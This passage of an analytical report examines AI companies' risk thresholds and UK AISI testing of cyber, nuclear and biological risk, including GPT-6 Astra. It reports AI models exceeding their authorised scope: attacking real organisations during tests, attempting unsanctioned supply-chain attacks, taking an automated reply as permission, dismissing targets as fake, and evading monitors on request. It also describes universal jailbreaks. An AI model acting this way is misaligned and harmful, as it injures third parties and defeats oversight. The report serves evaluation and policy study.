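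OpenAI could cite this result in its defence. A two-point shift some months after a single conversation, among people who volunteered for a paid survey, is far less serious than the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Persuasion is also not always harmful, since a model that supplies accurate facts may leave people better informed. Rules on political campaigning are arguably a better way to handle this risk than a capability threshold.

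One of the dangers Hackenburg and colleagues describe comes from the companies themselves. If both sides of a political argument rely on the same few models, the firms that build them could tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A company is poorly placed to write a threat model in which it is the threat, and this is one of the better arguments for a public tester with its own list of risks. Anthropic has gone some way towards writing one in its recommendations on automated research, where it considers malicious insiders and proposes controls on everyone up to the chief executive. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a persuasion threshold that would cover a company using its own models to tilt political arguments.

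### Cyberattack

Anthropic never had a cyber threshold, so it's a slight exaggeration to say that it dropped one. Version 2.2 of its policy listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed more study, describing the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models and document any salient results. It had not yet set a threshold because the right level was unclear, and because by the time models reached it there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities.

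Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, no longer mentioned cyber operations among the dangers it covered. GovAI found no explanation in the new policy and guessed that Anthropic might now think such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic. That guess fits Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The guess would also fit Anthropic's *Risk Report* of the same month, which concentrates on a few "particularly salient" catastrophic risks.

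Anthropic's general argument for rewriting its policy doesn't explain why the new version omits cyberattack. Anthropic argued that a company which holds back alone may let less careful rivals set the pace. That might justify turning a promise about cyberattack into an industry-wide recommendation, but the new policy contains neither. Cyberattack was still missing from the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July. In August the company published a 186-page report on its models' risks, which had no chapter on offensive cyber, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

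Anthropic went on testing its models' hacking abilities all the same. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe the result as evaluation without any policy commitment to trigger safeguards. (Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so its voluntary policy isn't the only place where it might deal with cyber risk.)

Less than two months after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with far stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. AISI had tested it before deployment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model could solve any at that level before April 2025.

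Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and move through. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The full attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it.

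Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview didn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of that range, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

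AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The jump between versions is awkward for testing built around releases, because a verdict on the version testers saw in April may be wrong about the version customers use in June.

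These ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The scores could therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended target such as a bank. They could also understate what a well-funded attacker could get out of the model, because AISI capped how much text the model could process in each attempt, and its performance was still improving when it reached the cap.

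AISI borrowed some of its methods here from METR, not Anthropic. It measures progress partly by time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, judged by how long a human expert would take. METR popularized this measure for software engineering. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months in November 2025. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by so much that the tests could hardly measure them. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time.

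### What happened after the findings

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview even though its framework had no cyber threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company also considered the model dangerous enough to launch an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. This is the best evidence in the three cases that a company can respond to a danger it has left out of its framework.

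It's harder to credit AISI with that response, because Anthropic launched its initiative when it announced the model, before AISI published its results. AISI had the model before deployment, so its private findings may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic also had its own tests and may have made the same decision without AISI. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which did modestly better on cyber benchmarks. Anthropic's safety framework had no cyber threshold to guide either decision.

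The UK government also used the findings to help organisations defend themselves. AISI says it tracks cyber progress to help governments prepare, and it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses. Alongside the Mythos results, AISI urged organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. This advice doesn't depend on any company's threshold. Following it makes organisations harder to attack even if the developer does nothing, but it leaves the work to the possible victims.

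There is no public sign that a finding on self-replication or persuasion led a company to delay a model or add a safeguard. OpenAI's earlier framework, from 2023, might have produced a different result for persuasion, because it compared a model's persuasiveness with what people could achieve. A finding that models beat champion debaters would have been difficult to ignore under that framework. It is much less certain that the finding would have stopped a release, given how quickly the persuasive effects faded.

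AISI could fill the gap with its own thresholds, which it began working on in its first year. But its published results on these three risks are mostly trends and comparisons, such as a success rate that rose from 5% to 60%, and they don't state a level at which someone should act. In chemistry and biology, AISI says it also assesses models "relative to labs' own risk thresholds", so it can tell a company when a model is close to that company's threshold. If the company deletes the threshold, AISI can keep running the test, but nobody has agreed in advance what a bad result would mean.

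Government testers may have good reason not to set a risk threshold. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that models would visibly cross. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large and expensive trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the company that built the model can't tell which side of the line it is on, a government tester with a few weeks of access may be wise to report only what it measured. This argument is most persuasive for self-replication, where the tasks are simplified and the harm is hypothetical, and less so for cyberattack, where a model has taken over a whole simulated network and the harm is familiar.

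A written threshold lets outsiders check a company's conduct against its promises, as OpenAI's handling of its model Astra illustrates. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI had described that level of ability in advance and said what it would do if a model reached it. Nobody could make the same check on Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose to be cautious, but it could have released the model to everyone in April without breaking any cyber threshold in its framework, whatever AISI had found.

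## Two UK tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

AISI published two tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late 2026, and both borrowed from AI companies. For one, AISI built a new cyber range called Zero Energy and compared the result with a capability threshold that OpenAI had written. For the other, it used Petri, a tool that began at Anthropic, to see whether Astra would attack computer systems unrelated to its task. AISI agreed with OpenAI about how well Astra could hack. But it found that Astra misbehaved in one serious way more often than OpenAI's earlier models, although OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best does what people want.

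### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions for the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack, and a model reaches the threshold if it meets either one. The first is that the model can, without human help, find zero-day flaws of every level of severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day is a security flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, an exploit is a way to use a flaw, and a hardened system is one set up to resist attack.) The second is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

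On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, and it promised to work with government agencies on further tests. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, and it released the model two days later. The UK's AISI agreed with the rating three months later, when it published its Zero Energy results on 1 December.

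OpenAI's published evidence is mostly about exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can develop exploits from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the training data, so it made a new test set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

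The announcement didn't specify which condition Astra had met. OpenAI's plain-English summary is a slightly looser version of the exploit condition. It describes the model as able to attack "many well-protected systems", but doesn't mention critical systems or every level of severity. A browser and an operating system are impressive targets, but two examples fall short of "many". An outside check on the strategy condition was therefore useful, even a late one.

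### The Zero Energy range

AISI needed a harder range because Claude Mythos Preview had taken over The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended company network, in April. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the new range. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

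Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and security software monitors them for signs of attack. The model starts with access to the network but no login, and has to gain administrative control of the research part.

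The designers of AISI's earlier ranges left a weak path for the model to find, but they left none in Zero Energy. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) wanted to know whether a model could discover and exploit a route that nobody had planned. This makes the test more realistic, because real companies don't deliberately leave attackers a way in. It also meant AISI couldn't be sure in advance that a way in existed.

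AISI tried three OpenAI models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor that it tested from 10 to 13 November, before its release.

| Model | OpenAI's rating | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

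Several conditions favoured the attacker, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), which takes most of them from AISI's technical report. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice and respond to an intrusion. One important set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well inside a simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins. Finally, a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

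In other ways, the tests may understate what the model can do. AISI thought that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it could improve the results. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### How far the result supports the Critical rating

According to Constantin, AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. A test on one simulated network provides almost no evidence about the exploit condition, which concerns many real, critical systems. But the test is relevant to the strategy condition, and a model needs to meet only one of the two, so the result could still be enough to support OpenAI's view.

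The strongest match is with the word "novel". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attack paths that the institute had not planted. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen in its earlier ranges. It would be hard to explain this behaviour as a model following step-by-step instructions.

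The test matches "only a high level desired goal" fairly well, because AISI gave the models an objective and no hints about how to reach it. But the objective was narrow, since it named the exact account the models had to take over. A higher-level objective, such as stealing a company's research, would leave the models to work out which account they needed.

"End-to-end" and "hardened" are weaker matches. Because of the router mistake, the models could skip a stage that a real outsider would have to get through. The network was hardened in its design, but nobody was watching it. A well-run company has people who respond to alarms, and a run of 15 or 42 hours would give them plenty of time to do so. A model that succeeds against hardened, unwatched machines might not succeed against a hardened organisation, and OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear which of these counts as a "target".

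The result supports the Critical rating but doesn't establish it. How strongly it supports the rating depends on how a model just below Critical would have done, and such a model might well have taken over an unwatched network too. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, which the Astra models beat, so the range separates a model rated High from two rated Critical. But Sol may have been far below the Critical threshold, in which case its failure doesn't show that the range is as hard as the threshold requires.

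It's hard to name a Zero Energy result that would have refuted the rating. If all three models had failed, the network might have had no way in. Even a clear failure on the strategy condition would have left OpenAI free to rely on the exploit condition. When either of two conditions is enough, it's easy to show that a model meets the threshold and hard to show that it doesn't. That design is sensible for a company that wants to be cautious, but it makes the company's verdict difficult for an outsider to check. Strong evidence against the rating would have to show both that Astra failed on targets human experts had broken into and that its zero-day exploits worked on only a few kinds of system.

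The closest thing to contrary evidence came from Irregular, another outside evaluator. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact flaws across a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI gave the model different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". Still, both of OpenAI's conditions use the word, and two competent evaluators disagreed about whether Astra could beat hardened targets.

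The result most embarrassing to OpenAI would have been a success for GPT-5.6 Sol. A win for Sol would have suggested either that OpenAI had underrated a model already on the market or that Zero Energy was too easy to support a Critical rating for anything. The usual fear about borrowed thresholds is that a government will accept a company's reassuring verdict, and in this case the verdict that AISI endorsed was an alarming one. (OpenAI's interest here is not entirely clear. A Critical rating delays a product and restricts who may use it, but it also advertises the model's skill to customers who want help with security.)

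AISI ran Zero Energy with Astra's safeguards off, so it also didn't test whether they were good enough to justify the model's release. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model can still go on sale if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI decided that Astra's did. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it added further filters. The UK therefore confirmed the part of OpenAI's decision that the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate. A published UK test of the safeguards would have been a stronger check on OpenAI.

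### Who controls the yardstick and the range

AISI used OpenAI's definition of Critical and did not publish its own. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains this definition. If OpenAI raises the threshold, a later model could do everything Astra did and be rated only High, while AISI's statement would still refer to the old definition. AISI guarded against this by also publishing its measurements, so anyone can compare a future model's results with Astra's 12 successes out of 12, even if the definition changes.

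The range was more clearly AISI's own. Unlike the benchmarks behind OpenAI's results, it was new and private, so no model could have learned its solution in training. But AISI needed outside help with the range from SpecterOps, which later became an OpenAI partner. SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would bring OpenAI's security tools to its own customers. AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra five days later.

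A company that offers its customers OpenAI's hacking tools benefits when OpenAI's models look good at hacking. There is no sign that this affected the range, and the NCSC's review of the design provides some protection. The problem is more general, though, because few firms can build a realistic target for the best models, and those firms are also natural business partners for AI companies.

### The supply-chain simulations

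Unlike Zero Energy, which examined what Astra could do, AISI's other test examined what it would choose to do. In the summer of 2026, models taking cybersecurity tests had gone outside those tests and attacked real organisations. This happened to Anthropic, to AISI itself in July, and to OpenAI, whose models compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters reported a similar case at Meta.

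Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) turned these incidents into a test in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through outside software that the target depends on, so it also harms that software's maintainers and other users. The attacks were unsanctioned because the instructions limited the model to certain networks. This threat model therefore came from real incidents, one of them in a government's own tests. OpenAI used a similar threat model, listing unauthorised actions by the model itself as one of two ways Astra could cause serious cyber harm.

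AISI couldn't safely run such a test on the open internet, so it simulated everything with Petri, which uses one AI model, the auditor, to play the world around the model under test. When Astra typed a command, the auditor wrote back what a real computer might have shown. It also played any people Astra contacted. In each scenario, Astra had a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. An automated process wrote 100 scenarios, and AISI ran each five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. AI judges then graded the records, using instructions the researchers had checked against human review.

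GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds because some runs used up their budget before the model reached that stage.

AISI also looked more closely at the 10 scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs of these scenarios. This fell to 4 of 49 when AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. But the original instructions had already named the permitted networks, and 4 attacks in 49 runs after an explicit ban is still a lot for actions of this kind.

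In the same 10 scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. The only reply Astra got was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its written reasoning that no human had sent the message. The message is a weakness in the test, since "use your best judgement" is an odd answer to a request for permission to attack a stranger. It's also the standard message in Inspect, AISI's testing software, so agents in many other tests receive it too.

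The main doubt about these results is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. It correctly spotted some errors in the simulation, and it sometimes justified attacking targets by saying they weren't real. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the rise from one model to the next. They also found that Astra reported errors that weren't there, once dismissing a string of characters as fake for being one character short when it was the right length. In some runs it described a target as probably real and attacked it anyway. Astra had broken the limits in its instructions regardless of whether it classified the targets as real.

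### OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, describes it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at "staying within its authorized scope". Less than four weeks later, AISI reported that Astra left its authorised scope more often than Sol did. OpenAI and AISI both based their claims on tests run without the usual safeguards. The rates below for OpenAI's tests come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

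| Test | What counted as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, planted targets | Attacking the test's own infrastructure instead of solving the task | 55% | 0% |
| OpenAI, blocked actions | Trying to get round a refusal by a supervising model | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI, warnings | Looking for a way round an access restriction or similar barrier | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI, office work | Causing harm such as an unauthorised payment or data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
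| AISI, supply chain | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6% | 29% |

OpenAI measured a broad range of behaviour, much of it in low-stakes office work. In a further simulation based on its staff's coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol did. AISI measured one severe kind of misbehaviour, in scenarios written to elicit it. A model can improve in general and get worse in one respect, so AISI's finding doesn't refute the claim that Astra is better aligned overall.

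The comparison with OpenAI's planted targets is more uncomfortable, because that test resembles AISI's. OpenAI and AISI both designed their tests after the Hugging Face incident, and both gave models nearly impossible hacking problems to see whether the models would cheat. Sol's rate was 55% in OpenAI's test and 6% in AISI's, while Astra's was zero in OpenAI's and 29% in AISI's.

The choice of target may explain some of this. OpenAI planted its targets in two services that were part of the test, while AISI's scenarios offered targets in the outside world. Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without learning to do the same for third parties. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match its planted-target test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they came up in training.

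Some of the gap between Sol and Astra may also reflect Astra's greater skill. AISI's headline figure counts runs that reached the last stages of a long attack, and a weaker model might give up or get stuck sooner. If so, Astra's attacks would be no less dangerous, but its inclination to attack would have grown less than it appears from the figures.

The wording of the instructions probably explains only part of the difference. Astra misbehaved much less in AISI's test once the instructions stated the limit explicitly, and in OpenAI's tests it never tried to get round a supervising model's refusal. But it still looked for a workaround in 19% of runs of the warnings test. It also left the planted targets alone, in a test that OpenAI uses for unstated limits.

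On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. AISI's simulations illustrate why the warning was needed. OpenAI's broad claim still holds, but its specific claim about authorised scope should have included an exception for difficult hacking tasks with loosely worded limits.

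### Did a borrowed tool bring a borrowed conclusion?

The UK government tested OpenAI's model with Petri, a tool designed at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Petri's lead author, Kai Fronsdal, published it with Anthropic's Samuel Bowman and others on the company's alignment research site in October 2025. Fronsdal is also the second author of the AISI paper, as a research affiliate of the institute. AISI mostly used Anthropic's Opus 5 as the auditor, the model that plays the outside world in the test.

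A general-purpose tool used the way AISI used Petri brings in very little of its maker's opinion, though OpenAI could fairly ask whether the arrangement is neutral. Petri has no pass mark and no built-in list of concerns for a hacking test. AISI designed the process that wrote the scenarios, decided which actions counted as an attack, and read records by hand to check that nothing in the prompts had encouraged the model. It also changed the tool, giving the auditor extra software for details it tended to get wrong and more chances to go back and correct its mistakes.

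A borrowed method can bring its maker's blind spots, though. Petri uses one AI model to invent a world for another, and this design led directly to the doubt about whether Astra recognised the simulation. Borrowing the method made AISI's testing faster and safer, but the testing also inherited the method's main weakness.

The case is good evidence that a government can borrow a company's method and still publish a result that an AI company would not welcome. It is weaker evidence against capture, because Anthropic, which made Petri, competes with OpenAI, whose model was tested. It would be stronger evidence against capture if AISI used Petri on one of Anthropic's models and published an equally unwelcome result.

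AISI depended more on OpenAI for access than on Anthropic for the method. OpenAI supplied a version of Astra without its cyber filters and let AISI read the model's full written reasoning. Without that reasoning, AISI could have counted the attacks but would not have known that Astra sometimes recognised the reply as automatic and still treated it as permission.

AISI tested Astra before its release, and the results didn't prevent the release. Souly and colleagues concluded that developers need defences beyond the model's own good behaviour, such as isolation and monitoring. OpenAI was already monitoring every use of Astra that involves tools, to stop unauthorised actions, and the AISI paper says that OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of what AISI saw. OpenAI's own results are a reason not to rely too heavily on monitoring, because Astra is better than Sol at controlling what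 its written reasoning reveals and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

### Companies' use of AISI's tools and results

Companies also borrow from the state. Inspect, which AISI made, supplies the routine parts of an AI test, such as giving the model its tools, passing messages back and forth and recording what happens. Souly and colleagues describe its basic agent as a standard choice for tests in which a model acts over many steps. Petri, the company tool that AISI borrowed, now has a version built for Inspect. Meridian Labs hosts that version, and AISI adapted it for the supply-chain simulations.

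This gives AISI influence over how other organisations test. A default setting in Inspect, such as the automatic reply that Astra treated as permission, can affect their results without anyone intending it to. If AISI changed that reply to a refusal, the rate of misbehaviour might fall in many of those tests.

Companies also include AISI's findings in their own assessments. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra included results from an early version of AISI's supply-chain simulations. AISI published a fuller account, with a more realistic simulation, 25 days after Astra's release, so customers who started using the model before then didn't have the government's best evidence.

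The range may have had a more direct effect on OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI finished testing that model on 13 November, and OpenAI rated it Critical at launch later that month. OpenAI could therefore have had the Zero Energy results when it made the rating, which was not possible for the original Astra. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future. If those companies start to treat solving Zero Energy as a sign that a model is dangerous, AISI will have helped to define the danger level without writing a threshold. The range will be less useful for telling the strongest models apart, since both Astra models already solve it every time. AISI can still compare them on speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the original's time and about 40% of the money.

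## Nuclear and biological risk: where the state may know more than the company

AI companies have a good claim to understand hacking because their engineers write and defend software. Their claim is weaker for nuclear and biological weapons, where governments employed specialists for decades before chatbots existed. If reliance means using the best knowledge available, companies should borrow from the state in these two fields. One company did so for nuclear risk. Borrowing is harder in biology because universities hold much of the knowledge and no single agency can provide it.

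### The nuclear classifier

Much of the important information about nuclear weapons is secret, so an AI company can't easily tell whether its model is revealing something dangerous. Anthropic concedes that a private company would struggle to evaluate this risk alone. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw harmful answers from Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic took part voluntarily, and the work started about six months before a presidential memorandum called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

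After the red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency had written the list at a level of secrecy low enough to share. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, software that sorts conversations into these two groups.

The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy, so neither could share its best evidence for testing the classifier. Instead, Anthropic generated test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the classifier had correctly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Anthropic then made adjustments, and the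 two sides repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful and roughly 80 were harmless, which is a small sample for estimating the false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, where dangerous conversations are rare, most of that classifier's alarms would be false.

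The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which looks at several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

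Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a group it has since set up to develop shared threat models, tests and safeguards. But in January 2026, five months after Anthropic's offer, a research update from the forum still described uncertainty about which nuclear safeguards companies should build, which it attributed partly to the sensitivity of the information.

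It's hard to see capture in this arrangement. The NNSA supplied the threat model and checked the answers, while Anthropic supplied the software and decides what to do about flagged conversations. Anthropic did have a commercial interest. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as partly a search for safe ways to use Claude in top secret settings, which would make the government a customer as well as a tester. But a company that wants an agency's business has a reason to please the agency, and the usual worry about capture is that the agency will try to please the company.

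Anthropic's work with the NNSA on the classifier was vulnerable to politics. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, not over the classifier. A week later an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but it would lose the people best able to tell when the indicators were out of date.

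### Company thresholds for biology

The main company thresholds for biological weapons depend on what kind of person a model would help and what it would help them do. The table gives the versions in force in late 2025.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | With what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts (a second route covers models that need no human help) | Developing highly dangerous new threats |
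| Anthropic, lower level | People with something like an undergraduate science degree | Making and using weapons |
| Anthropic, higher level | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantially improving their weapons work |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Causing additional harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI and Anthropic put help for inexperienced people at the lower risk level and help for experts or states at the higher one. Anthropic has since reorganised its two levels around existing and novel weapons. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by resources, so it would cover a trained biologist working alone on a small budget, who would not count as a novice under OpenAI's definition. None of the companies gives a number for how much help is too much, and Anterola and colleagues found the evidence in biology too limited to set one.

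The novice threshold has affected company decisions. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The threat model behind it, that AI could help novices cause biological harm, was in print before any company had a safety framework. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers for this worry, both of which first appeared in June 2023, three months before Anthropic published its first framework. Emily Soice and colleagues asked whether language models could "democratize" access to biotechnology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Jonas Sandbrink distinguished chatbots, which might lower the barriers for unskilled people, from specialised biological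 design tools, which might increase the harm a skilled person could do. Company staff may have had the same idea independently, but they were not the first to publish it.

By December 2024 Sandbrink had co-written AISI's guide to one of its main methods for testing models in biology. So where the UK's tests and OpenAI's framework share an idea, it most likely came from the same small group of biosecurity researchers.

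### What AISI measures in biology

AISI uses the novice framing mostly when it studies people. When it tests models working alone, it compares them with experts. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By late 2025, the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs, and the best models were almost 90% better than experts at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment.

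To see how much of this knowledge reaches untrained users, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure with viruses. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with access to leading AI models as for those with only the internet. AISI judged feasibility with a 10-point scoring guide, which it checked by having some AI-written instructions carried out in a laboratory. It also tests models on photographs like those a confused beginner might send, and models first outperformed experts on these in mid-2025.

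AISI has also run laboratory studies. It says novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It is hard to tell how much the model helped, because AISI's public account leaves out how many people took part and how well they would have done without it, and people who consult a model more may simply be more motivated.

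AISI also tests the companies' safeguards against biological misuse by trying to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. It found one in every system it tested, but the expert time required rose from 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

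### The trial with 153 novices

The largest public test of novice uplift came from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Earlier hands-on studies were either short or involved ten people or fewer. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and had them work without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus. The materials were harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so they would not form a usable procedure.

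Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. This comparison is close to the one in OpenAI's High threshold. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success before the trial began.

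That measure was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

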